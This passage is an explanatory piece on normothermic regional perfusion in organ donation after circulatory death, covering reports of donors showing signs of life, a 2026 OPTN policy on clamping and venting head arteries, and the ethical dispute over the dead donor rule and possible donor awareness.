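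Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to the agency, says in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that donors showed "signs of life" when blood returned to the brain. The article does not describe these signs. A gasp would show that part of the medulla was working again, but not that the donor felt anything. People resuscitated after several minutes without circulation usually take much longer than that to regain consciousness, so donors are unlikely to experience anything in the first moments, though this becomes harder to rule out the longer the pump runs.

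OPTN's board approved the first national policy on NRP on 6 November 2026, effective 6 December. It requires surgeons to clamp the arteries to the head and cut them open above the clamp. If a clamp leaks, the blood drains out through the opening instead of building up enough pressure to flow through the brain. The policy also recommends against muscle relaxants, which would hide any movement that might warn the team.

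Supporters of NRP point to the shortage of organs. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and about 12 die each day. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, told NPR that NRP increases the number and quality of organs and is safe when surgeons do it properly. *Organ procurement organizations should develop policy regarding surrogate consent* finds strong observational evidence that NRP works better than removing the organs quickly without a pump, but discusses whether families should have to consent to it specifically.

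Morgan doubts that the policy adds much protection, because most surgeons already both clamp and open the arteries. If she is right, the policy will mainly help donors whose surgeons would otherwise only clamp the arteries. She also objects that the board adopted it as an emergency measure before the public could comment.

The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross has a more basic objection, which is that restarting the circulation undoes the reason for declaring these donors dead. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take organs only from people who have died, and doctors declared these donors dead because their circulation had stopped for good. Supporters can reply that the declaration still holds if blood never returns to the brain, which the clamps are meant to prevent.

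That dispute is about when a person counts as dead, and it would remain even if every clamp held. But whether a donor could experience the surgery depends almost entirely on the clamps. If no blood reaches the brain, it stays electrically silent and goes on dying as it would without the pump. If blood does get through, the donor may be in a worse position than the pigs' brains at Yale, because the donor's brain is fresher and the blood contains no drugs to dampen its activity. Giving every donor an anaesthetic would guard against suffering, but it could also suppress the gasps and movements that reveal a leak. Recording an EEG during the procedure would leave those signs intact, but the team would have to look at the waveform rather than rely on a BIS score, which the pump's pulses or electrical noise might raise.
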